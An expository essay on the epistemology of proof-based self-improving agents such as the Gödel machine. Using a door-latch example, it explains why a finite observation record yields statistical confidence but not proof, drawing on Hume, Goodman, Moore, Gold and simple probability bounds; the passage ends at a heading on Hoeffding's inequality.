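# Why an agent that proves facts about its environment from data gets confidence, not certainty

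## How an agent turns observations into theorems

A proof-based agent is a computer program that observes an environment, acts on it, and decides what to do by deriving statements in a formal logic. Suppose such an agent operates the latch of a door. It has sent the command to open 1,000 times, and each time a sensor has reported an open latch. The stored sequence of these commands and reports is the agent's record. Before it relies on the door again, the agent needs a proof that the latch will open on the next command. The record is good reason to bet that it will, but a proof requires more, and whether the agent can have one depends on what it assumes in addition to the record.

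### Formal systems and soundness

A formal system has a language, which is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, with rules that determine which strings are sentences. Some sentences, called axioms, are accepted without proof. Inference rules allow new sentences to be derived from earlier ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, allows "B" to be derived from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and a theorem is any sentence that appears in a proof. A program can therefore check a proof mechanically, whatever its sentences are about.

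The strings have meaning only under an interpretation, which specifies which objects the names refer to and which relations the predicates express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines an argument as valid if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false, and a deductive system as sound if it derives only valid arguments. If the agent's deductive system is sound, its theorems hold in every world where its axioms hold, but soundness does not guarantee that they hold in a world where some axiom fails.

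Philosophers also call single arguments sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as sound only if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound formal system can therefore produce an unsound argument. Suppose the agent has the axiom "whenever the command goes out, the latch opens" and the premise "the command goes out at trial 1,001". It can prove the theorem "the latch opens at trial 1,001" in two short steps. But if the bolt rusted solid after trial 1,000, the door stays shut, so the axiom is false and the argument is unsound, even though the formal system is sound and the proof has no gap.

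The problem gets worse if the agent then adds the observation "the latch did not open at trial 1,001" to its theorems. It now has both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so one false axiom about a latch can ruin the agent's reasoning about everything else.

### The Gödel machine

The fullest specification of such an agent is *Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003, revised to a fifth version by December 2006). It describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal sentences that refer to their own unprovability. The design is theoretical, and a researcher interviewed in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) was still trying to build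 such a program.

In that interview, Steunebrink describes the machine as two programs that run in parallel. A "Solver" does the useful work, such as operating doors, while a "Searcher" looks for improvements to any part of the software, including itself. The Searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs. The machine runs a rewrite only when the last line of its proof has a prescribed form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. This theorem states that starting the rewrite at a given time yields higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. In the latch case, a candidate might delete the routine that checks whether the door is open before the agent drives through. The deletion saves time on every passage but is a good idea only if the latch is reliable, so its proof has to contain some theorem about the latch.

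Such proofs start from six classes of axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how the machine's internal state changes from one step to the next, for example that an instruction pointer goes up by one unless a jump is due.
- Reward axioms fix the costs of computing and acting and the value of certain inputs, for example that total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms restrict the inputs that the environment can produce in response to the machine's outputs; they may name a set of possible probability distributions or go as far as a complete forecast.
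- Uncertainty axioms, which Schmidhuber groups with those for manipulating strings, are the standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus, statistics and probability theory.
- Initial state axioms give the contents of memory at the first step, including the program's own code.
- Utility axioms define the goal, typically the expected sum of future rewards.

A designer can vouch for most of this list because they chose the goal, wrote the initial program and selected hardware that follows a specification. Someone also has to write the environment axioms, but the designer can't vouch for those in the same way, because nobody built the environment to match them.

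Schmidhuber proves that executing any rewrite the machine accepts is better than waiting for a later one. The proof assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot establish for itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a closely related agent that departs from a default action only when it has a proof that the alternative has at least equal expected utility. Their guarantee that the agent does no worse than the default holds "as long as we believe that the theorems of T are actually true", where T is the agent's formal theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, let alone the truth of all its theorems, so trust in the theory has to come from outside it. If the axioms are inconsistent, the machine might approve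 any rewrite at all, and the rusted bolt is one example of how an inconsistency can arise.

### From memory to theorem

The 1,000 openings happened after the designer had finished, so none of the six classes of axioms contains them. Observations enter a proof through a separate instruction, "state2theorem", which is one of six that work on the proof and the rewrite. The other five append an axiom, apply an inference rule, delete a theorem to free storage, install a candidate rewrite, and test whether the last line is a target theorem.

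The machine's whole memory is a string of bits, and "state2theorem" takes two positions in that string, *m* and *n*, as inputs.

1. It checks that the positions lie in the permitted range and, by a fixed protocol, that the bits between them will not change while it reads them. If either check fails, the instruction has no further effect.
2. It reads the machine's clock to obtain a time label *t* that falls shortly after the start of the call.
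3. It appends to the proof the theorem "bits *m* to *n* at time *t* were *z*", where *z* is the string it found there.

In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 on bits 6 to 9 produces the theorem that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. Checking the bits and reading the clock took the 5,555 steps in between. The theorem is not derived from the axioms. Schmidhuber justifies it by arguing that the computation so far has already demonstrated its truth. He adds that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs, and that the result can then serve as a theorem without a proof from first principles.

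The first step needs a check because the routine that reads the machine's state is itself part of that state. An instruction pointer changes many times while a routine reads it, so any value the routine reports is out of date. The memory region might also contain the routine's own working variables. Schmidhuber proposes that the hardware copy fast-changing values into a reserved area at regular intervals, and notes that the machine can sometimes deduce a value it cannot observe by analysing the running code. Some values will remain unavailable by either method. Steunebrink, who met the same problem in engineering, told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning normally assumes the data do not change during the reasoning, and that this assumption fails when the data include the reasoner's own running state. His experimental system, Sleight, by default interrupts a process before inspecting it.

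None of this is an obstacle for the latch. Let bit 17 hold the sensor's report, with 1 for open and 0 for closed. If the agent calls "state2theorem" on bit 17 after every trial, it gets 1,000 theorems of the form "bit 17 at time *t* was 1". More realistically, it copies each report into storage before the next input arrives and reads the copies when it needs them. The time in each theorem is then the time of the reading, not of the trial. To get from "this cell holds a 1 now" to "the sensor reported a 1 at trial 412", the agent needs its hardware axioms to argue that nothing altered the cell in between.

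### What the theorems are about

By this point the agent's proofs contain three kinds of statement, all written in the same format but justified very differently. Some are mathematical, such as "a string of 1,000 ones contains no zero". These follow from the axioms of arithmetic, so no observation could count against them. Others report what memory holds, such as "bit 17 at time 7,775,555 was 1". Each of these describes one physical object at one moment and could have been otherwise. The agent wanted the third kind, called general statements here, which go beyond the record. Examples are "the latch always opens" and "the latch will open at trial 1,001".

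Fallenstein and Soares similarly regard formal logic as a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of an agent's future versions, but a poor one for reasoning about the physical environment. This distinction makes sense because a program is a finite string, and an agent with a copy can inspect every bit of it. The agent has no such copy of the latch, only 1,000 reports about it.

Even the reports are less certain than they look. The hardware axioms explicitly exclude the environment's inputs, so they do not connect bit 17 with the latch. A sensor that detects the motor turning will send a 1 even if the bolt has sheared off. To infer "the latch was open" from "bit 17 was 1", the agent needs an environment axiom, roughly that the bit is 1 only when the latch is open. A second sensor could support that axiom, but it would only supply another bit, which would need an axiom of its own.

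### When memory can be altered

An agent also needs an axiom about its memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring dropped the usual assumption that an agent keeps a perfect record of its past. A real agent's memory is physically part of the environment, so the environment can change it. They call a record true if it contains exactly one action and one observation for every past step, and if each earlier state of the record survives unchanged as the beginning of the later one. They call any other record counterfeit. They then ask whether an agent, even one with unlimited computing power, could tell from the inside whether its record is true.

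An agent can sometimes detect tampering with its record of past actions and observations. Orseau and Ring's first theorem rests on a simple test for an agent that chooses its actions by a fixed deterministic rule. For each point in its record, the agent can compute which action the rule would have produced given the earlier observations. If the record contains a command to the latch where the rule would have had the agent wait, somebody or something has tampered with the record.

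A record that passes this test may still have been altered. The second theorem describes an environment that lets the record grow by some number of steps, deletes the latter half of the new entries, replaces the last remaining observation with a different one, and repeats. The actions always match the agent's rule, so the agent notices nothing, while the number of alterations grows in proportion to time. In the latch example, suppose the agent's rule is to send the command every time, and after every ten trials the environment deletes the last five entries and replaces the last remaining observation. A record of 1,000 openings then represents 2,000 trials, of which 1,000 have been deleted and another 200 have had their observation replaced. If every deleted trial and every replaced observation was a failure, the latch failed 1,200 times out of 2,000, although the record contains only openings.

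An agent with a reliable clock would detect this fraud, because the record would be too short. Orseau and Ring also consider such agents, though with arguments rather than full proofs. An agent that tries to predict well or collect reward tends to settle into behaviour that a program can compute. An environment that can compute this behaviour can also fabricate an entire past of the right length, with the right actions in it. In their construction for the predicting agent, the environment waits until the behaviour has settled, then switches the whole record back and forth between all 0s and all 1s as observations. For the latch, the record would alternate from one step to the next between a long history of unbroken failure and one of unbroken success. An agent that acts to learn as much as possible about its environment appears to be harder to fool, since its actions are hard to predict.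 They argue that it can be deceived only finitely many times, but caution that some mechanical transformation of the record might get around this limit. Encryption helps only if the environment gives the agent some way to write to its own memory.

These results show only what is possible. Orseau and Ring designed the environments to deceive, and the paper gives no evidence about how often an ordinary memory chip fails. Schmidhuber grants that all physical hardware is prone to error, and he sketches a probabilistic version of his machine for that reason. The same logical point applies to the latch, since an agent cannot in general establish that its record is intact by examining it, because a counterfeit can pass the same examination. The agent therefore has to take "memory and sensors work" as an axiom, and every theorem that depends on an observation also depends on that axiom.

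### The step beyond the record

Suppose the agent has that axiom and the axiom is true. The agent then has 1,000 true theorems, each about the latch at one past moment, and none about trial 1,001.

Steunebrink, who had worked on implementing the Gödel machine, came to think that the proof-based approach fails at this step. "We cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity," he told Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, and a proof that holds in a controlled setting may not apply in a situation the designer did not foresee. He turned to systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and test them against experience. Schmidhuber held that formal proof still makes sense in an uncertain world, provided the axioms include the standard ones for probability and expected reward. He also maintained that any prior assumption about the environment that a scientist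 can write down can be added to the machine as an axiom.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Schmidhuber is right that the assumptions can be formalised, and a sound system will then draw only conclusions that follow from them. But formalising the assumptions doesn't make them true, and Steunebrink doubts whether they are true. For the latch, the dispute comes down to the practical question of which axioms the agent must add to its record before it can prove a general statement.

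## Why a finite record cannot prove a general statement

Suppose one agent operates a latch that opens on every command, and another operates a latch that opens on its first 1,000 commands and then stays shut. After 1,000 commands, both agents have the same record. If they also share the same axioms, they can prove exactly the same theorems, yet "the latch always opens" is true for only one of them.

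### The two-environments argument

We can turn this comparison into a short proof. Suppose the agent's axioms permit the breaking latch, meaning that they are all true in a world that contains it.

1. In that world the record is true as well, because the breaking latch opened on each of the first 1,000 commands.
2. Suppose the agent could derive "the latch opens on every command" from its axioms and its record.
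3. A sound system derives only what holds in every world where the axioms and the record hold. The sentence would therefore hold in the world with the breaking latch.
4. In that world the latch stays shut on command 1,001, so the sentence is false there. Hence no such derivation exists.

The same argument shows that the agent cannot prove "the latch will open at trial 1,001". If the axioms also permit the steady latch, the agent cannot prove that the latch will fail at that trial either. A longer record does not help, because a latch that has opened a million times could still break at command 1,000,001. More computing power does not help either, because no such proof exists.

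To get its proof, the agent needs an axiom that is false for the breaking latch. The weakest such axiom is the conditional "if the latch opens on the first 1,000 commands, it opens on every later command". Any axioms that yield the proof also yield this conditional, by the deduction theorem. This standard result of logic converts a derivation of a conclusion from a premise into a derivation of "if the premise, then the conclusion". The axioms must therefore already imply the step from past to future before the agent sends its first command.

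Once the 1,000 openings are on record, the conditional "if the latch opened 1,000 times, it always opens" is true if the latch always opens and false if it ever fails. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has the same reason to doubt the conditional. An axiom that sounds more like physics, such as "the bolt never wears and the motor never loses power", cannot be more certain than the conditional if it is strong enough to imply it, and it can usually fail in more ways. If such an axiom is false but the latch still always opens, perhaps because the bolt wears too slowly to fail during the building's lifetime, the theorem is true by luck and the proof gave no reason to believe it.

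Some philosophers hoped for a rule that would lead from data alone to general conclusions. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) quotes Bas van Fraassen's description of this ideal as an objective and rationally compelling rule of calculation that supports general conclusions "without recourse to anything outside the data". Van Fraassen added that no such rule exists. Rudolf Carnap made the most sustained attempt to find one, although his inductive logic aimed at less than proof. He thought a machine could often compute how strongly given observations confirm a given hypothesis, but could not invent the hypotheses.

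Hilary Putnam's reply to Carnap extends the example of the breaking latch. For any computable rule that predicts the next observation, one can build an environment that runs the same rule and then does the opposite. For example, a latch could contain a copy of the agent's prediction program and stay shut whenever the program predicts that it will open. This latch is itself computable, so no computable rule predicts well in every computable environment. Sterkenburg starts his investigation from this argument, which philosophers generally take to show that a universal prediction method is impossible.

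### Hume's dilemma and Mill's premise

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume divided the objects of human reasoning into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Thought alone can establish relations of ideas, such as that three times five equals half of thirty. He argued that past experience of a matter of fact, such as that bread nourishes, gives "direct and certain information of those precise objects only", and only for the period in which the experience took place (text from IntraText). He asked what justifies extending that experience to the next loaf.

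The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's answer as a dilemma about how to justify the Uniformity Principle, the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Anyone who infers from past loaves to the next one presupposes this principle, so an argument for the inference needs an argument for the principle. A demonstrative argument would have to show that the principle's negation is a contradiction. But "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change", and the breaking latch, for example, can be described consistently. A probable argument, which relies on experience, would presuppose the principle it was meant to support. If the agent defends the principle by pointing out that its last 500 predictions all came true, there is still a possible environment in which prediction 501 fails.

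A proof-based agent does not escape this dilemma by deducing "the latch always opens" from a suitable environment axiom. Hume claims that demonstrative arguments reach only necessary conclusions. This would be false if "demonstrative" simply meant "deductive", since a valid deduction from a contingent premise can have a contingent conclusion. The encyclopedia instead takes a demonstrative argument to be one that makes no appeal to observation. The agent's deduction is valid, but Hume's question then applies to the environment axiom, which neither thought alone nor the record can establish.

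Scholars disagree about whether Hume denied that inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones are justified. He attributed these inferences to custom, a natural instinct that he thought might be less prone to error than reasoning. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making only a psychological claim, that no process of reasoning produces them. The dispute matters for whether people are entitled to expect bread to nourish them. It matters much less for the agent, because a proof would be a chain of reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and both sides agree that Hume found no such chain.

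In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill stated the missing premise explicitly. He held that every induction can be written as a syllogism, a two-premise deduction, whose ultimate major premise is that the course of nature is uniform. For the agent, this premise would be an added axiom. But Mill also held that people learn it by induction from many narrower regularities, which makes the reasoning circular in the way Hume described.

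Mill observed that a chemist who measures a property of a newly discovered substance once can trust the result for all samples, while countless black crows do little to establish that all crows are black. He considered the heart of the problem of induction to be why, if nature is uniform, one instance is enough in the first case and thousands are too few in the second. "Nature is uniform" is therefore not yet a usable axiom for an agent, because it doesn't specify which regularities continue. Reasoning with probabilities still requires a premise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) includes a table of correspondences between deduction and induction, in which prior probabilities take the place of non-logical axioms.

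### Why "the future resembles the past" fails as an axiom

Bertrand Russell, in *Principle of induction*, defined the uniformity of nature as the belief that everything that happens is an instance of some general law that has no exceptions. Suppose the agent adopts this as an axiom to rule out the environment in which the latch breaks after 1,000 commands. The axiom doesn't rule it out, because "latches of this type open on their first 1,000 commands and on no others" is also a general law, and the breaking latch fits it without exception.

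Nelson Goodman made this problem precise in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a colour word, "grue", which applies to anything examined before a certain time if it is green, and to anything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue. The next emerald examined after it will be green if the future resembles the past with respect to "green", but blue if it resembles the past with respect to "grue". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* lists Goodman's riddle among the important non-probabilistic treatments of the subject, and the riddle arises before anyone assigns probabilities.

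A similar word for the latch is "gropen". A trial is gropen if its number is at most 1,000 and the latch opens, or if its number is above 1,000 and the latch stays shut. The latch opened in all 1,000 recorded trials, so every recorded trial was both open and gropen. Suppose the agent has the axiom "whatever property all recorded trials had, the next trial will have too". It can then use "open" to prove that the latch will open at trial 1,001, and "gropen" to prove that it will stay shut. Taken literally, the axiom therefore leads to a contradiction, from which the agent can derive anything.

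Weakening the axiom to "some property of all recorded trials will continue" removes the contradiction but makes the axiom useless. The latch that breaks satisfies it, because its later trials are still gropen.

Goodman argued that we cannot dismiss "gropen" as artificial just because its definition mentions a trial number and that of "open" does not, since which definitions need a trial number depends on which words one starts with. Let "grut" apply to the first 1,000 trials if the latch stays shut and to later trials if it opens. Someone who grew up with "gropen" and "grut" would define an open trial as one that is gropen up to number 1,000 and grut afterwards, and could make the same objection to "open".

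Goodman proposed that people may project "entrenched" words, meaning those with a long history of successful projection, such as "green". This describes scientific practice fairly well, but it gives the agent no proof, since a history of success is another finite record. Some real products do follow gropen-like regularities, such as a trial licence that expires after 1,000 uses. A usable axiom therefore has to name the properties that will continue, and whoever chooses them is making a specific claim about the environment.

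### What a finite record does prove

Observation is still useful in proofs. If the agent's only axioms about its environment state that its memory and sensors are accurate, whether it can prove a claim depends on the claim's form.

| Claim about the latch | Can a finite record prove it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| It opens at every trial | No | Yes, with one failure |
| It fails at some trial | Yes, with one failure | No |
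| It opens at each of trials 1 to 1,000 | Yes, after trial 1,000 | Yes, with one failure among them |
| It fails only finitely often | No | No |

The contrast between the first two rows is the basis of Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which scientists test universal laws by trying to refute them and never verify them. But refutation also needs an axiom that the sensor reports "shut" only when the latch is shut. A loose wire that always produces a 0 would "refute" the reliability of a perfect latch.

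An agent can check every case when there are finitely many, but even then it needs an axiom to conclude that the results will still hold after the check. Suppose a keypad accepts four-digit codes. The agent can try all 10,000 and find that only one opens the door. This proves only whether each code worked when the agent tried it. To conclude that no other code will open the door later, the agent must assume that the keypad's response depends only on the code entered. If the keypad changes its code at midnight, that assumption is false, and a different code will open the door the next day.

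The agent can prove more if it starts with a short list of deterministic candidates. Suppose it has an axiom that the latch is one of four types: it always opens, it fails on every 64th command, it breaks after 500 openings, or it breaks after 5,000. The record of 1,000 openings rules out the second and third types. If the latch also opens at trial 5,001, only the first type remains, and the agent has proved that the latch always opens. This proof depends on the axiom, which excludes the breaking latch that fails at trial 1,001.

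This works only if the candidates are deterministic. A latch that fails at random once in 1,000 trials on average can still open any number of times in a row, so no record of openings can rule it out. The candidates must also remain distinguishable during the test. Edward F. Moore proved in 1956 that a test that separates one pair of candidates may leave another pair in the same state, after which no further test can tell them apart.

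### Moore's black boxes

Moore's paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, concerns machines with a finite number of internal states. A fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the input, and each state produces a fixed output. The experimenter can choose inputs and read outputs but cannot see the machine's state.

We can treat the latch as such a machine, with a single input, the command to open, and an output of "open" or "shut" after each command. If the agent has the axiom that the latch has at most 1,000 states, the record of 1,000 openings is enough to prove that the latch always opens.

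The 1,000 commands led the machine through a sequence of 1,000 states, each with the output "open". If a state occurred twice, the machine is in a loop, because the fixed rule always leads from the same state to the same successor. Every state in the loop has the output "open", so the latch opens on every later command. If no state occurred twice, the sequence includes all 1,000 of the machine's states, so they all have the output "open" and the latch never fails.

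The argument fails if the bound is raised by just one state, to 1,001. The machine could then have 1,001 states in a ring, 1,000 in which it opens and one in which it stays shut. If it starts in the shut state, it opens 1,000 times and then stays shut at trial 1,001.

For a real latch, 1,000 states is very few, since a ten-bit counter alone has 1,024. A latch with a 32-bit counter can have more than 4.29 billion states, and at one trial per second the agent would need about 136 years to complete the test. Even a small machine can take a long time to test if it has several inputs. A lock with two buttons that opens after one particular sequence of 20 presses needs only 21 states to keep track of progress, but there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and the right one may be the last that the agent tries. A bound on the number of states therefore makes a conclusive test finite, but the test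 can still be very long. Moore's general result also requires that every state can be reached from every other, since no experiment can show what a machine would do in states it can no longer enter.

Without a bound on a machine's number of states, no finite test of it is conclusive. Moore's second theorem states that for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same outcome but that further experiments could distinguish from it. This holds even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine. The proof, as *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains it, is that the observed transitions may be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Observation can therefore establish a minimum number of states but never a maximum.

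A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the example of a box with two buttons and a light. Someone presses the buttons in various sequences for an hour and finds that one button turns the light off and the other turns it on. A machine with two states would produce all of these results, but so would a larger machine that behaves differently after some sequence that nobody pressed.

Fields argues that the theorem applies well beyond laboratory automata, because any finite series of discrete, recorded observations can be described as the trace of a finite machine. He uses it in an argument about quantum theory, but he also draws the more ordinary consequence that no finite record can demonstrate that all its entries came from the same physical system. In his example, an observer has only a Geiger counter. A cobalt-60 source of 100 microcuries at a distance of one metre typically gives a reading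 of 3 counts per second, and so does a caesium-137 source of 400 microcuries at two metres. Somebody could swap one for the other without changing the observer's record. Similarly, if a locksmith had replaced the latch after trial 600, an agent whose sensor reports only "open" or "shut" could have no record of the change.

Fields notes that, under Moore's theorem, a scientist can still model a system as if it had only the states observed so far and design the next experiment on that basis. However, the scientist cannot treat the model's completeness as an established fact. The agent's bound on the number of states must therefore come from somewhere other than the experiment, such as the designer's knowledge of how the latch was made.

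### Being right without being able to prove it

An agent that cannot prove a general statement may still arrive at the right one. E. Mark Gold studied this possibility in 1967 with a model of language learning, in which a language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The learner receives endless information about an unknown language, one unit at a time, and guesses the language after each unit. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a class of languages is learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every language in the class, makes the same correct guess at every step after some finite time. This is called identification in the limit.

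The definition requires the learner to reach the right answer, but not to recognise that it has done so. *Language identification in the limit* illustrates this with a learner that always guesses the set of strings it has seen so far. If the language is finite and every string in it eventually appears, the guess is correct from some point on. But the learner can never tell whether it has reached that point, because the next string may be new.

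Suppose the axioms permit a steady latch, which always opens, and, for every number *k*, a latch that opens *k* times and then stays shut forever. The agent guesses "steady" until the first failure, then guesses the latch that breaks at that trial. This procedure eventually reaches the right guess for every permitted latch. If the latch breaks, the first failure leaves only one candidate, so the agent can prove its guess. If the latch is steady, the guess is correct from the first trial, but the agent can never prove it, because after any number of trials infinitely many latches that break later are still possible.

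An agent that acts on its best current guess would use the steady latch successfully from the start. One that waits for a proof, as Schmidhuber's machine does before rewriting its own code, would wait forever. But the first agent's guarantee doesn't specify when its guess will become correct. If the latch is going to break at trial 40,000, the guess is wrong until then, and the agent discovers the error when the door doesn't open.

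For some classes of languages, no learner can meet even this weaker standard. As *Language Generation in the Limit* recounts, Gold proved that identification is impossible in general when an adversary lists the strings of the unknown language one by one, even for the regular languages, a simple family that finite automata can recognise. The regular languages include every finite language and some infinite ones, such as the set of all strings made of the letter *a*. Suppose a learner can identify every finite language. The adversary shows it "a" over and over until it guesses the language that contains only "a", as it eventually must. The adversary then adds "aa" and repeats the two strings until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two, then adds "aaa", and so on. Over time the adversary lists the whole infinite language, while the learner changes its guess infinitely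 often. The two-environments argument applies at every stage, because the strings shown so far fit both a finite language and the infinite one.

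## What probabilistic axioms let the agent prove

With the axiom "the latch always opens", the agent can prove that the latch will open at trial 1,001, but a single failure makes its system inconsistent. Without any axiom about the latch, it can prove nothing about future trials. An axiom about probabilities lies between these extremes. Suppose the agent assumes that every command has the same chance *p* of failing, whatever happens on other commands, but doesn't assume a value for *p*. A failure at trial 1,001 is compatible with every value of *p* except zero, so the agent can record it and go on reasoning. The agent can still prove theorems from this axiom, for example that a latch with a 1% failure rate has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of opening 1,000 times in a row.

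The drawback of this tolerance shows when the axiom is false. Suppose the agent's axiom fixes *p* at one in 1,000, and the latch then fails on 1,000 commands in a row. The axiom gives that record a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, which is tiny but greater than zero, so neither this record nor any other finite one strictly contradicts the axiom.

### The set M and its theorems

The environment axioms of the Gödel machine can take this form. Schmidhuber supposes that the inputs come from an unknown probability distribution μ in a given set M. A distribution assigns probabilities to possible input sequences. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, all possibilities together have probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. For the latch, each value of *p* determines one distribution, and M contains all of these distributions.

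Schmidhuber suggests several options for M, from broad to narrow. M might contain every distribution that a program can compute from the history so far. More narrowly, the designer might assume that the environment is an unknown deterministic program, and give low probability to programs that take long to run. The designer might also assume that the current input always reveals the environment's complete state, or even that the environment's whole future course is known in advance.

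He illustrates what such axioms make provable with this theorem, given here in slightly simplified notation:

∀t₁ ∀μ ∈ M: [1 ≤ t₁ ∧ t₁ + 15597 < T ∧ s₅:₉(t₁) = 01011 ∧ x₄₀:₄₄(t₁) = 00000] → ∃t: [t₁ < t < t₁ + 15597 ∧ P_μ(x₁₇:₂₂(t) = 011011 | s(t₁)) > 998/1000]

- "∀t₁ ∀μ ∈ M" means "for every time step t₁ and every distribution μ in M". The agent therefore does not need to know which distribution is the right one.
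- The first square bracket contains four conditions, joined by "∧" for "and". The step t₁ is 1 or later, more than 15,597 steps of the machine's lifetime T remain, bits 5 to 9 of its internal state s are 01011, and bits 40 to 44 of its input x are all 0.
- The arrow means "if the first bracket is true, then so is the second".
- "∃t" means "there is a step t", which here must come after t₁ and fewer than 15,597 steps later.
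- "P_μ(… | s(t₁))" is a probability under μ, given the machine's state at t₁. The theorem puts the probability that input bits 17 to 22 are 011011 at step t above 998/1000, or 99.8%.

Schmidhuber gives the bits no meaning, so suppose that 01011 records that the agent has just sent the command to open, 00000 reports that the motor has no fault, and 011011 reports that the latch is open. The theorem then means that whenever the agent sends the command to a motor without a fault, there is a step shortly afterwards at which the sensor reports "open" with a probability above 99.8%.

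Because "∃t" stands outside the probability, there is one particular step at which the latch opens with this high probability. This is a stronger claim than a 99.8% chance that the latch opens at some step or other. But "∃t" comes after "∀μ", so the step may differ between distributions, and the agent may be unable to tell which step it is.

Whether the agent can prove such a theorem depends on M. If M contains every computable distribution, it contains the latch that breaks after 1,000 openings, so the agent cannot prove the theorem for trial 1,001. Restricting M to latches with a constant failure rate and independent trials excludes the breaking latch, but M still contains a latch that fails 10% of the time. Because its trials are independent, that latch has a 90% chance of opening at trial 1,001 however often it has opened before, so the claim "for every μ in M, the latch opens at trial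 1,001 with a probability above 99.8%" is still false.

The designer could also remove from M every latch with a failure rate of 0.2% or more. The agent could then prove the claim before its first trial, so the 1,000 openings would add nothing. For the record to matter, the agent needs a different kind of theorem, about a procedure that turns records into claims.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

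Schmidhuber calls μ an "unknown" distribution when he introduces M and a "prior" distribution when he explains the theorem. "Unknown" suggests a fact about the latch, such as how often it sticks, while "prior" suggests the agent's degree of belief before it has seen any data. Halpern, in *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, gives each idea its own logic. "More than 90% of birds fly" concerns a distribution over the objects in the world. "The probability that Tweety flies is greater than 0.9" is about a particular bird, and it concerns a distribution over possible worlds. In any one world Tweety either flies or does not, so the number can only describe how much weight someone gives to the worlds in which he flies.

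The difference between degrees of belief and frequencies affects which axioms tolerate exceptions. Suppose the agent accepts the sentence "for every trial, my degree of belief that the latch opens is above 0.9" and then sees the latch stick at trial 412. Its degree of belief that the latch opened at trial 412 is now 0, which contradicts the sentence. The same observation does not contradict the frequency statement "the latch opens in more than 90% of trials".

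Before trial 1,001, however, the agent needs a degree of belief about a single trial. To get it from a frequency, the agent has to choose a reference class, the set of cases over which the frequency is calculated. It could use all trials of this latch, all latches of this model, or only trials in wet weather, and each class may give a different number. Halpern shows that one logic can contain statements about both frequencies and degrees of belief, and the third part of the journal version, *An analysis of first-order logics of probability* (1990), covers how to combine them. He also proves that these logics have no complete set of axioms in general. Some statements that follow from the agent's assumptions will therefore have no proof, so the agent cannot take a missing proof as a sign that a statement does not follow.

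The formal rules allow either reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* notes that the systems it discusses are compatible with all common interpretations of probability. Campi (2024), in *Inductive Reasoning Under Consistency*, treats every probability as a degree of belief. On his view, someone who assumes independent trials is describing how they expect observations to unfold, without claiming anything about nature.

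He illustrates this with a routine in the Matlab software that the manual describes as a generator of normally distributed random numbers. A user who believes the manual can calculate that the mean of 50 such numbers will lie between −0.42 and 0.42 with 99.73% probability. But the routine is deterministic once the user has chosen a starting value, and the calculation doesn't take into account how the routine works. To find out whether the figure fits the routine, the user has to run it with many starting values and count how often the mean falls in that range.

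The theorems below hold on either reading of *p*. Here *p* stands for a frequency, because an agent that has to get through a door needs to know how often the latch sticks.

### The bound after 1,000 openings

Suppose the trials are independent and the latch has the same unknown failure rate *p* in each. (Whether real trials meet these conditions is a separate problem.) The agent can then derive an exact bound in four steps.

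1. The latch opens at any one trial with probability 1 − *p*.
2. Because the trials are independent, their probabilities multiply. The latch opens *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. The designer chooses an error probability δ, such as 0.05. The equation (1 − *p*)ⁿ = δ has the solution *p* = 1 − δ^(1/n).
4. Any latch with a failure rate above this value produces an unbroken run of *n* openings with a probability below δ.

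For 1,000 openings and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.30%. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3, the 95% bound after *n* trials without failure is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The agent can now test a latch 1,000 times, claim that its failure rate is at most 0.30% if it opens every time, and make no claim otherwise. If the true failure rate is at most 0.30%, the claim cannot be false. If the rate is higher, the agent makes a false claim only when the latch opens 1,000 times in a row, which has a probability below 5%. The procedure's error probability is therefore at most 5% for every distribution in M, so its confidence level is 95%.

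Despite the latch's perfect record, a failure rate of 0.30% would mean that it sticks about three times in 1,000 trials on average and has only a 5% chance of opening another 1,000 times without a failure. Whether that rate is low enough for the rewrite that deletes the door check depends on how much time the check takes and how much a collision wastes. If the check takes one second and driving into a shut door wastes 200 seconds, the deletion saves time on average as long as the latch fails less than once in 200 trials, or 0.5%. The bound of 0.30% is below that threshold. If the latch had failed once in the 1,000 trials, a similar exact calculation would give a bound of about 0.47%, only just below the threshold.

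### Hoeffding's inequality

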